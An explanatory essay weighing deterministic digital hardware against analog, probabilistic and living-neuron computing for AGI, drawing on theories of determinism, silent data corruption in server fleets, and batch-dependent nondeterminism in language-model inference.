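# Should artificial general intelligence run on deterministic hardware? The cases for digital, analog and biological computing

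## The question and the kinds of hardware

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work people can do, rather than one task such as chess or translation. The closest systems today run on digital chips, which represent everything as 0s and 1s and which engineers design to be deterministic, so each input has exactly one possible output. Some other circuits compute with continuously varying voltages, some use electrical noise as a source of randomness, and a few laboratories compute with living nerve cells. Researchers disagree about whether AGI should run on these alternatives or stay on deterministic digital chips.

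Those who favour deterministic hardware argue mainly that it makes a machine easier to control. If a machine always gives the same output for the same input, engineers can replay a failure step by step, and a test of one copy holds for every other copy. Supporters see no good reason to give up these advantages in what may be the most powerful machine anyone has built.

Opponents of deterministic hardware point out that the brain is noisy, yet it achieves general intelligence on very little power. They argue that exact repeatability wastes energy and is unnecessary because neural networks tolerate small errors. Some go further and hold that intelligence depends on properties of brain-like material that digital chips lack.

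Three standards help in comparing the candidates. Reproducibility is whether someone else can rerun a computation and get the same result, either bit for bit or within a stated tolerance. Safety is whether people can find out what a system will do before it does harm, and can correct or stop it. Efficiency is how much energy, time and silicon a task takes at a given accuracy. A reproducible machine can still be unsafe, because it can repeat a harmful action exactly. Low power draw doesn't guarantee efficiency either, since a chip that draws a tenth of the power saves no energy if it has to do the work twenty times.

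### What counts as general intelligence

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten abilities taken from psychological testing, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, and weights them equally. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could conceivably meet either definition without meeting the other.

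The disagreement over how to define intelligence is old. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions, and argues that further evidence about what AI can do will not settle the matter, because rival parties use the word to serve their own ends. Events in September 2026 support this argument. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even a single benchmark left room for argument, because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

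Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found researchers divided over whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that it arrived with the first large language models, which were clumsy but general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. His objection comes closest to the subject of hardware because it concerns how much data and computing power intelligence requires. But all these definitions describe what a system can do or how efficiently it does it, not what it is made of, so they leave the choice of hardware open.

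### What the hardware has to do

A neural network is, in effect, a very long calculation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it. A large model has many billions of them. During training, the network processes examples and a procedure adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the trained network to get an output. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, and most of the hardware's work is fetching them from memory, multiplying by them and adding up the results. Fetching them uses a large share of the energy. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) identifies data movement as the main consumer of power on most computing platforms.

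A language model computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software then usually picks one of these words at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly it favours them. A word with score s gets a probability in proportion to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first word has a 73% chance. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At a temperature of 0 the software skips the random draw and picks the word with the highest score.

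Programmers choose to include this randomness. The chip itself can be fully deterministic, and the "random" numbers usually come from a formula that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same value.

### How a digital circuit erases noise

The voltage on a wire is never exactly what the designer intended, because heat disturbs the electrons, neighbouring wires interfere, and transistors vary slightly in manufacture. A digital circuit tolerates these errors by using only two ranges of voltage, with a gap between them, to represent 0 and 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) gives the example of an inverter, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. To send a 0, the inverter must put out at most 0.5 volts, but the next circuit reads anything up to 1 volt as a 0. To send a 1, it must put out at least 3.5 volts, but the next circuit reads anything above 3 volts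 as a 1. If the noise is less than half a volt, the next circuit therefore still reads the correct value and puts out a clean signal of its own.

Restoring a signal this way takes energy. While the input moves across the 2 volts between 1 and 3, the output has to move across the 3 volts between 0.5 and 3.5, so somewhere in that range a small change in input must produce a larger change in output. Only an amplifying component can do that, and amplifying components draw power.

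An analog circuit has no gap between ranges, because every voltage stands for a number. A reading of 0.61 volts may be correct, or it may be 0.60 volts plus noise, and there is no way to tell which from the signal. Suppose a voltage V passes through two stages, f and g, and picks up a small error before each. MIT's *The Digital Abstraction* (2023) gives the analog result as g(f(V + ε₁) + ε₂), which includes both errors, and the digital result as g(f(V)).

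The difference grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a signal between 0 and 1 volt goes through 100 stages, each of which should pass it on unchanged but adds a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.01 volts. Without restoration, the errors accumulate but partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of stages, reaching 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 volts. A signal that enters at 0.60 volts then comes out between 0.40 and 0.80 volts about 95% of the time. With 95% confidence, a receiver could distinguish about 25 levels after one stage, but only two or three after 100. If every stage erred by 0.01 volts in the same direction, the total error would be 1 volt, the whole range of the signal.

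With restoration, each stage compares its input with 0.5 volts and puts out a clean 0 or a clean 1. A bit flips only if the error at a single stage exceeds 0.5 volts, which is fifty times its typical size. If the errors follow the bell curve, that will never happen in practice. If the noise is ten times worse, at 0.1 volts a stage, the analog signal is lost, but the digital chain gets the bit wrong only about once in 35,000 tries. At 0.2 volts a stage, the digital chain gets the bit wrong 36% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The digital chain also carries less information per wire. Each wire holds one bit, so it takes five wires to match the 25 levels with which the analog wire began.

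Digital arithmetic also has errors. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann observed that a machine built for ten-digit numbers must round the twenty-digit product of two of them to ten digits, and that this round-off does much the same harm as analog noise. He saw the advantage of digital machines as one of degree. With the technology of the day, an analog precision of one part in a thousand was easy and one part in a million was impossible, whereas a digital machine needed only a few more digits. He also remarked that round-off, unlike noise, is completely determined. That matters more here than the difference in precision, because a digital machine repeats the same error whenever it runs the same steps, and so does an identical machine.

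Some of an analog circuit's error also repeats. In simulations of analog circuits that learn, *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) gave each transistor a fixed offset, typically 10 millivolts, in the voltage at which it switches on, and added fresh noise to every voltage reading. Unlike the noise, which changes a chip's readings from moment to moment, the offsets are lasting differences between chips. Because of them, according to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021), nobody can make a perfect clone of an analog device.

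A reliable system can still be built from noisy parts. *Neural Networks Built from Unreliable Components* (2013) analysed an associative memory, a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged version of it, and found that it still worked when its neurons were noisy. Each neuron applied a threshold, which kept errors from building up, much as it does in a digital circuit. This worked only up to a certain level of noise, as in the chain of 100 stages.

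### Four candidates

Digital chips do arithmetic with transistors that act as switches. AI usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), digital chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. Weights on a digital chip are stored as bits, so anyone who has them can copy them to another chip without loss. Digital designs also benefit from each new generation of smaller transistors, whereas analog designs, as Yousefzadeh notes, need a complete redesign each time, and their parts become more sensitive to noise as they shrink.

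Analog chips compute with continuous physical quantities, such as voltage, current or the brightness of a light beam. Many do the arithmetic inside the memory that stores the weights, which is called in-memory computing, and so move much less data. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists lower power per operation as an advantage of analog circuits where low precision is enough, and device mismatch and drift over time as disadvantages. A complete system may not keep this power advantage, and Yousefzadeh thinks digital chips may do better overall because they have better transistors. In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar proposed that the most efficient computation mixes analog and digital, and that the brain uses so little power (12 watts, by his figure) partly because it does this. The historian George Dyson goes further in *The Third Law* (2019), claiming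 that nature uses digital code for genes but relies on analog computing for intelligence and control. He means this as a warning, because he expects programmers to lose control of analog systems.

Probabilistic chips use noise to generate random samples. In a typical design, the basic circuit flips between 0 and 1 at random, and a control signal sets how much of its time it spends at 1. Engineers connect many of these circuits so that they influence one another. The network then keeps moving through patterns of 0s and 1s, some more often than others, and reading its state amounts to drawing a random sample. A digital chip has to calculate its samples with a formula, and designers hope that physical noise can produce them with less energy. Two runs will not match bit for bit, so another laboratory can reproduce only the statistics of the results.

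Living neurons are the hardware least like an ordinary computer. Biologists grow nerve cells on a plate of electrodes, which deliver electrical pulses to the cells and record the pulses the cells produce. These pulses, called spikes, resemble digital signals in that they either occur or do not, but their timing varies continuously. Von Neumann saw both digital and analog elements in the nervous system. The cells also grow, rewire themselves and die, so the machine changes while people are using it.

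Neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose design borrows features of the brain such as spikes, is not a fifth candidate. Many of the best-known neuromorphic chips are fully digital, including IBM's TrueNorth and NorthPole, SpiNNaker2, and Intel's Loihi 2, although people often assume that neuromorphic hardware is analog. The largest Loihi 2 system described in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) joins 1,152 chips and can hold a billion artificial neurons, with weights stored as 8-bit numbers. The cores of the original Loihi work without a common clock. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) explains that they stay synchronized by exchanging messages that mark the end of each time step. Loihi 2 uses fixed-point arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not affect the result unless a total grows too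 large for its register. A machine with both features can be as deterministic as any other digital computer.

Other neuromorphic chips, such as BrainScaleS-2, do have an analog core. A computer can also be analog without resembling a brain. Vannevar Bush's differential analyzer, which von Neumann called the first large computing machine, calculated with rotating disks.

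## What "deterministic" means, and whether internet computing is deterministic

A digital chip's voltages, temperature and power draw differ slightly each time it runs. Engineers still call the chip deterministic because they look only at the 0s and 1s. The computer scientist Edward Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, or descriptions, and not of physical things themselves. Whether a model is deterministic depends on what counts as its input and on what an observer records of its behaviour. If Lee is right, nobody can say whether the internet is deterministic, or whether AGI should be, without specifying a model.

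### What counts as input and output

In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee defines a deterministic model as one that has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. The hard part is deciding what counts as an input. Some programs read data while they run, and their results may depend on when the data arrives. Whether such a program is deterministic depends on whether the arrival time counts as an input. The programming newsletter Computer Things treats user input as a kind of nondeterminism, and its example is a textbook program that copies whatever the user types. That program has exactly one possible output if the keystrokes count as input, but could print anything if they don't.

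Edwards, in *On Determinism*, puts the definition into symbols:

p(s, c)(i, e) = (d(s, i), b)

Here s is the design, such as a program, and c is the set of choices that a compiler or chip maker makes in implementing it. The finished system, p(s, c), receives the declared inputs, i, and everything else in its surroundings, e, such as the room temperature. It produces the outputs that matter, d(s, i), along with side effects, b, such as heat and running time. The system is deterministic if the outputs that matter depend only on s and i, not on c or e. Edwards therefore describes determinism as a boundary between what the designer decides and what the implementation is free to vary.

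The official standard for the C programming language doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, even though C has a reputation for determinism. After the call foo(a=1, a=2), the variable a may hold 1 or 2, depending on the compiler. C programs can also read the time of day, and Edwards notes that such a program is deterministic only if the clock and the fine details of its running speed count as inputs.

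Engineers who build control systems define determinism differently, by timing. NI, a maker of test equipment, uses the word for how consistently a system finishes its tasks within a set time. A program that always gets the right sum, in anywhere from 1 to 30 milliseconds, has deterministic output, but its timing varies too much to control an airbag.

*The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (2018) instead calls a process deterministic if an agent could find out in advance everything the agent could learn afterwards. Reading the next entry in a database qualifies, because the agent can look the entry up first. Displaying a random bit doesn't qualify if the agent has no way to measure what determines the bit. The two definitions can lead to different classifications of a formula that generates "random" numbers from a starting value. Lee can call the formula deterministic by counting the starting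 value as an input, but under the 2018 definition it is nondeterministic for anyone who can't find out that value.

Lee also requires a model to have fidelity, meaning that the physical thing has to behave as the model describes, closely enough and often enough to be useful. This requirement is Lee's answer to the objection that the account is too permissive, since a vague enough description makes anything deterministic. For example, a coin toss always ends with the coin somewhere. Fidelity is harder to achieve in an analog circuit than it looks. Suppose an engineer rounds a noisy voltage to the nearest tenth of a volt. A true value of 0.61 volts will nearly always come out as 0.6, but a value of 0.65 will come out as 0.6 on some readings and 0.7 on others. Digital circuits avoid this problem by keeping their signals out of the gap between the voltage ranges for 0 and 1.

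Physics can't settle the matter either. Lee gives the example of two billiard balls that strike a third from opposite sides. Newton's laws allow only one outcome if the two arrive at different times, but more than one if they arrive at the same instant and the masses differ. Yet quantum physics has deterministic interpretations. An engineer can choose a deterministic model and build a machine that matches it. In a 2016 talk, *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, Lee remarked that when the two don't match, an engineer considers the machine at fault, whereas a scientist would fault the model.

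### Predictability, correctness and understanding

A deterministic process can be impossible to forecast. One example replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats the step with the new number. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, and each number completely determines the next. But a small difference in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average, so two starting values that differ by one part in ten billion give unrelated results after about 35 steps. Someone who knows the starting value only approximately therefore can't predict the later values, although a digital computer that starts from the same stored number will produce the same series each time.

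Some calculations are unpredictable because they are long. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle whose solution required the result of squaring a number about 80 trillion times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number each time. The answer was fixed from the start, but without Rivest's secret shortcut, the only known way to find it was to do all the squarings, and nobody finished until 2019. Random processes can also be predictable in aggregate. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but a million tosses will give between 499,000 and 501,000 heads about 95% of the time.

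Determinism doesn't guarantee correct answers. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files at Facebook to core 59 of one processor. The software had to compute 1.1 to the power of 53 and drop the decimals, which should give 156. Core 59 gave 0 every time, though it computed 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. Because the software used the result as a file size, it treated the files as empty and didn't save them. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes a case from Google in which a core always made the same mistake when encrypting data. The same core could decrypt the result correctly, so a test on that core alone would have found nothing wrong, but every other machine that decrypted it got gibberish.

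Determinism also doesn't make a machine understandable. A neural network computes its output from its input in billions of simple steps, and an engineer can record every one. Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, argues that such a record isn't an explanation, because it doesn't help a person judge whether the output is justified. People can follow only a few steps of reasoning at a time, using rules they already accept. If a model turns down a loan application, the applicant can't learn why from a complete list of the model's multiplications.

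### The argument from the internet

An informal argument for deterministic AGI starts from the internet:

1. Most internet computing is deterministic.
2. This is why it is reliable.
3. Developers will build AGI on this infrastructure and connect it to the internet.
4. So AGI should be deterministic.

The argument has no recognized author and no standard published defence. The developer's essay *Taming non-determinism* is similar in spirit. It describes how engineers added layers on top of unpredictable physics until the whole system behaved deterministically, and treats language models as the next and hardest case. Lee gives the best published support for the first two steps, crediting deterministic models with much of the success of digital technology. But the title of his 2024 talk continues "Pick One!", and he doesn't draw the conclusion about AGI.

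### How much of the internet is deterministic

Processors are the best evidence for the first step. A modern processor starts some instructions early, overlaps others and keeps recent data in fast memory nearby. But its designers guarantee that any instruction that reads the machine's state will get the same result as if every instruction had run in order. They don't guarantee how long this takes. Lee points out that, at the level below instructions, chips perform the same logical functions billions of times a second for years without a mistake.

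Large databases extend the same idea across many machines. A company keeps copies of its data on several computers, called replicas, so the service survives if one breaks. In the standard design, a replicated state machine, all the copies start in the same state and apply the same commands in the same order. The order matters because if an account holds $100, a $50 deposit followed by 10% interest leaves $165, while interest followed by the deposit leaves $160. The processing also has to be deterministic. If each replica generated its own random bonus for an account, the copies would no longer match, so designers have one machine generate the number and send it to the others as part of the command.

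The network between the machines guarantees much less. Messages take different routes, wait in queues of different lengths and sometimes arrive out of order. The slides *More Deterministic Software for Cyber-Physical Systems* give the example of an aircraft door that must receive the command "disarm" before the command "open". If "disarm" travels through another component, "open" may arrive first, and no reasonable assumption about the network makes it safe to open the door when that command arrives.

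One remedy is to stamp each message with the time and process messages in the order of their stamps. Each machine then has to wait until no message with an earlier stamp can still be on its way. In the scheme in Lee's 2016 talk, a machine may process a message with time stamp T once its own clock has passed T + C + L + E, where C is the longest time the sender may spend computing, L is the longest network delay, and E is the largest error between the clocks. With limits of 2, 10 and 1 milliseconds, the machine waits until 13 milliseconds after the stamp. If a message with an earlier stamp arrives after that, one of the limits was wrong, and the machine can report a fault. Google independently developed a very similar technique for its Spanner database. The waiting adds delay, and the order is guaranteed only if all three limits hold.

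Nondeterminism also arises inside a single computer. Programs often split their work into threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that holds 5. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. The operating system decides how the threads take turns, and that order may differ between runs. Lee (2006) called threads "wildly nondeterministic" for this reason. Lee doesn't think parallel work has to be nondeterministic. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), his forthcoming book *Deterministic Concurrency* traces the problem to the models programmers choose.

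Elsewhere, engineers introduce randomness on purpose. If two devices on a wireless network transmit at the same moment, their signals collide and both must try again. If both waited the same time, they would collide again, so each waits for a random time, and the range of possible waits grows after each failure. In classic Ethernet, two devices choose between 2 waiting times after the first collision, then among 4, then among 8. The chance that they pick the same time all three times is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1 in 64. Fixed waiting times would also work, but someone would have to assign each device a different one.

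Secret keys need randomness even more, because the encryption that protects passwords and payments fails if an attacker can guess the key. Between 2006 and 2008, because of a mistaken edit, the Debian version of Linux made keys with almost no randomness except a process number with 32,768 possible values. An attacker could therefore generate every possible key of a given type in advance.

Whether most internet computing is deterministic therefore depends on whether we count processor instructions or whole services. Nearly all the instructions are deterministic, but many services, taken from a user's request to the reply, are not. When two people try to buy the last ticket to a concert, a few milliseconds of network delay may determine who gets it, even when the system is working properly.

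### Silent data corruption in server fleets

The guarantee has exceptions even at the level of instructions. Hardware sometimes computes a wrong result and gives no sign of an error, which is called silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes the problem at Google, which found a few faulty cores, called "mercurial" in the paper, per several thousand machines. At Facebook, Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors.

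Later figures are no better. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres had defects that the manufacturers' tests missed. The industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupted data, and the figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms, with no clear improvement in the newer ones. Meta (2025) also reported about one fault per thousand devices. Its older figure, for stray bit flips like those cosmic rays cause, was one per million.

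The risk for a single machine remains small. Processors that Mitra and colleagues already knew to be faulty produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. But a fleet of a million chips would contain about a thousand faulty processors, and at that median rate they would together produce about twenty wrong outputs a day.

*SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a system for finding faulty processors, separates logic bugs from electrical defects. Every chip of a given design shares its logic bugs, so identical machines still produce the same results, even when those results are wrong. An electrical defect affects only one chip or a few, so a test of one copy may not hold for every other copy.

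The faulty core at Facebook failed consistently. Its errors looked random at first, but when engineers ran the program in a single thread, certain numbers always went wrong. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller et al., 2026) found that many defects are less regular. The study used modified programs that ran the same instruction twice on the same inputs and compared the results, and tested them on more than 3,000 suspect or known-defective servers at Google. The tests identified 100 defective servers, and the new comparisons caught 39% more of them than the usual checks of a program's final output. On a defective chip, two runs of one instruction could give different answers depending on what else the chip had been doing. Only one of the servers analysed showed its fault in a test of a single instruction.

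AI training is particularly exposed to silent corruption because it keeps thousands of chips busy on one calculation for weeks. If one device in a thousand is faulty, about sixteen of the 16,384 GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3 would have been faulty. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of that training. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.4% of them, or about six, to silent corruption. Google encountered silent corruption every week or two while training Gemini.

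Both counts probably miss cases, because corrupted values are seldom easy to detect. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million corrupted values. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily spot. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers.

Digital hardware is still deterministic in Lee's sense, because the model of the processor allows exactly one result. That is why engineers can call any other result a fault. The fleets show that physical chips match the model with very high probability, but not with certainty.

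### What makes the internet reliable

Determinism is only part of the reason the internet is reliable. Engineers also design it on the assumption that messages will go missing. The sending computer cuts a file into numbered packets, the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive, and the sender repeats any that go unacknowledged. If the network loses 1% of packets at random, the chance of losing the same packet four times in a row is one in 100 million. The receiver uses the numbers to put the packets back in order. The file comes out identical every time, although the routes, delays and number of repeats vary.

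AI developers handle broken machines in a similar way. They save the state of a training run at intervals, and when a part fails, they replace it and continue from the last saved copy. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* calls this the dominant method of fault tolerance in AI training. Llama 3's developers had to recover this way about every three hours during training.

The replicas of a database have to agree on the order of commands even when some machines have crashed. They use consensus protocols, which typically accept a command once a majority of the replicas has recorded it. With five replicas, any two majorities of three share at least one machine, so the group can't accept two conflicting histories, and it can keep working with two machines down. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine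 may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others will ever reach agreement. Designers deal with this by assuming limits on delay or by adding randomness. In Raft, a widely used protocol, each machine waits for a random time before it proposes itself as leader, so that two candidates seldom split the vote.

Determinism can even make failures worse. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main navigation computer and its backup ran the same software. On both computers, a number was too large for the space reserved for it, and they shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket broke up soon afterwards. The backup would have helped against a random hardware fault, but it failed in the same way as the main computer because it ran the same deterministic software on the same kind of input.

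Still, the methods that cope with disorder often depend on determinism elsewhere. Consensus on the order of commands is useful only because each replica turns the same commands into the same data. Some systems catch silent corruption by running a calculation twice and comparing the results, which is simplest if healthy machines always produce the same result. Meta, for example, can repeat training steps on spare "shadow" machines and halt the run if the results differ. According to the online notes *silent data corruption*, Google made its training deterministic so it could replay suspicious steps.

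Ordinary retries don't catch silent corruption, because they begin only when something visibly fails. Mitra and colleagues warn that large distributed systems are often built on the assumption that faulty hardware will crash or hang, and that this assumption no longer holds. Google has seen damaged database indexes return wrong answers to some queries, depending on which replica handled them. So determinism explains part of the internet's reliability. It defines the right result, but engineers need other methods, some of them random, to get that result from unreliable parts.

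### From the internet to AGI

Even if the internet were deterministic and reliable for that reason, it wouldn't follow that AGI should run on deterministic hardware. Billions of people use the internet, and their brains are noisy. They can use it because their devices send messages in the agreed format, which doesn't restrict how the sender decides what to write. An AGI on analog chips or living neurons could connect in the same way, through a digital interface.

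The premise that developers will build AGI on today's infrastructure adds little support to the argument, because determinism doesn't automatically pass from one layer to the next. Threads can make a program nondeterministic even on a deterministic processor, and software can pick a language model's next word at random on a chip that adds no randomness. Conversely, a file transfer delivers exactly the same file even though the network behaves differently each time. Lee shows that combining two deterministic parts can also produce a nondeterministic system. A program may always compute the same command for a motor, and the motor's equations may allow only one motion for each sequence of timed commands. But the program doesn't specify when it will send the command, so the two together allow many motions.

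A defender could reply that AGI differs from a human user because it may run as millions of copies and act faster than anyone can check. That is a serious reason to want control over it, and being able to replay its actions might help. But this argument is based on the risks of AGI, and it would be just as strong if the internet had never been deterministic.

Lee's 2024 talk argues for something close to the opposite conclusion. People want proof that an autonomous machine will behave safely, and they also want it to adapt to situations it has never met, and Lee holds that these goals conflict. One of his arguments uses Bayes' law, the rule for revising the probability of a statement S after an observation O:

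P(S | O) = P(O | S) × P(S) / P(O)

If someone is already certain of S, then P(S) is 1 and P(O | S) equals P(O), so the result is 1 whatever they observe, and they can't learn anything about S. This doesn't count against deterministic hardware, because a machine can have only one possible output and still be uncertain about the world. An ordinary spam filter, for example, revises its probabilities with every email using fixed arithmetic.

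The internet example still shows that engineers can promise determinism at particular layers, such as the processor's instructions, the contents of a file or the state of a database, while letting timing, routes and voltages vary. The designers of an AGI could do the same. Lee suggests treating an AI as engineers treat a noisy sensor, or limiting what it can do, as some aircraft limit the commands a pilot can give. An AGI on a noisy chip might have to send every payment through a simple digital program that rejects anything above $1,000. The program would give the same result for the same payment every time, and engineers could test it thoroughly. They still couldn't rerun the reasoning that led the AGI to propose the payment, unless the layers beneath were deterministic too or someone had recorded every random event in them.

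## Why a language model can answer the same request differently

At a temperature of 0, a language model does not choose its words at random, so on a deterministic chip the same question should get the same answer every time. Yet commercial services often give different answers, even when nobody has changed the model or the settings. The differences come from rounding and from the way software divides arithmetic among the parts of a chip. Engineers now have several ways to remove them, most of which slow the model somewhat.

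### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that sets its size, and the chip rounds the result of every addition to fit.

Suppose a machine rounds every sum to three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. The result depends on the order of the additions, but repeating either order always gives the same result.

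*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to zero: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. A program added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Language models usually work with much less precise numbers. A common format, BF16, keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits.

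### From server load to a different answer

If a GPU handled one request at a time, it would fetch billions of weights from memory and do very little arithmetic with each. Servers therefore group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and process them together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is.

The batch size in turn affects the order of addition. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which spreads its work over many cores. A large batch has enough sums to give every core whole ones to compute. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then combines the parts. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers and two cores. In a batch of four rows, one core adds a whole row from left to right. In a batch of one, the first core computes a + b while the second computes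 c + d. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4 and the machine rounds to three significant digits, the large batch gives 1000 and the small batch gives 1010, even though no other user's data has entered the sum.

These small differences pass from layer to layer until they reach the scores for the next word. They usually have no effect, because the best word leads by more than the rounding error, but when two words are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the two leading words swapped places after one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change BF16 can represent at that size.

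The model reads its own output before choosing each word, so one different word usually changes the rest of the text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with 350 requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each request once alone and once in changing batches, generating 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The two texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

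*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this changes an answer. Two models were given 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, all at temperature 0. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, changed its wording on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama-3.1-70B changed its wording on 484 and its answer on 16. The share of correct answers hardly changed, staying between 93.7% and 94.0% for the Qwen model. Server load doesn't seem to make a model better or worse, but it does change which problems the model gets right. That matters when investigating why a particular answer was wrong, or when comparing two models whose scores are half a point apart.

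When a model operates other software, its output includes commands, so a changed word can also change what the model does. Qi and colleagues cite a test in which 2 of 188 requests led to a different command when the batch changed. For image generators, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same picture if the batch changes, and reported no known fix that had been tested on such models.

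### Why thread timing is not the main cause

A popular explanation is that cores finish at slightly different times. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition varies from run to run. Programmers call this operation an atomic add. The hardware ensures that no addition is lost, unlike in the two-thread counter described earlier, but it doesn't control the order.

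Thinking Machines Lab showed that atomic adds, which can sum numbers in a different order on each run, are mostly not why answers vary during inference. The calculation that produces an answer normally contains no atomic adds, because kernels can combine their partial sums in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bitwise identical. When it processed one row of a matrix alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed, and the difference was the same on every run.

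A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore give the same answers. As with other systems, whether it counts as deterministic depends on what is treated as input. The server is deterministic for an operator who treats all the requests as input, but it can seem nondeterministic to a user, who controls only one request and can't see the rest. According to Thinking Machines Lab, servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips have the same problem as those that use GPUs.

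Keeping the batch fixed doesn't always make a model's answers identical. On Nvidia's H100 chip, Qi and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly, with no other request in the batch, and still got different texts. In one set-up, four runs produced two versions. The change from 24.625 to 24.5 came from these experiments. The variation stopped when they switched off one of Nvidia's kernels for attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier words of a text against one another. They didn't establish what happens inside that kernel. Engineers therefore have to test the kernels they rely on.

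### The first fix and its price

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by writing kernels with batch invariance, which means that the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others the server processes with it. Only matrix multiplication, attention, and normalization (a step that keeps the signals at a steady size) needed new kernels, because only they add up long lists of numbers.

Attention was the hardest operation to fix. It adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and a long text leaves a GPU badly underused unless the kernel splits the sum. The usual method divides the text evenly into as many pieces as are needed to keep the cores busy. 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one level of load and two pieces of 500 at another, which changes the order of addition. The new kernel uses a fixed piece size instead, so it always cuts 1,000 tokens into three pieces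 of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

To test the kernels, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in 8. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

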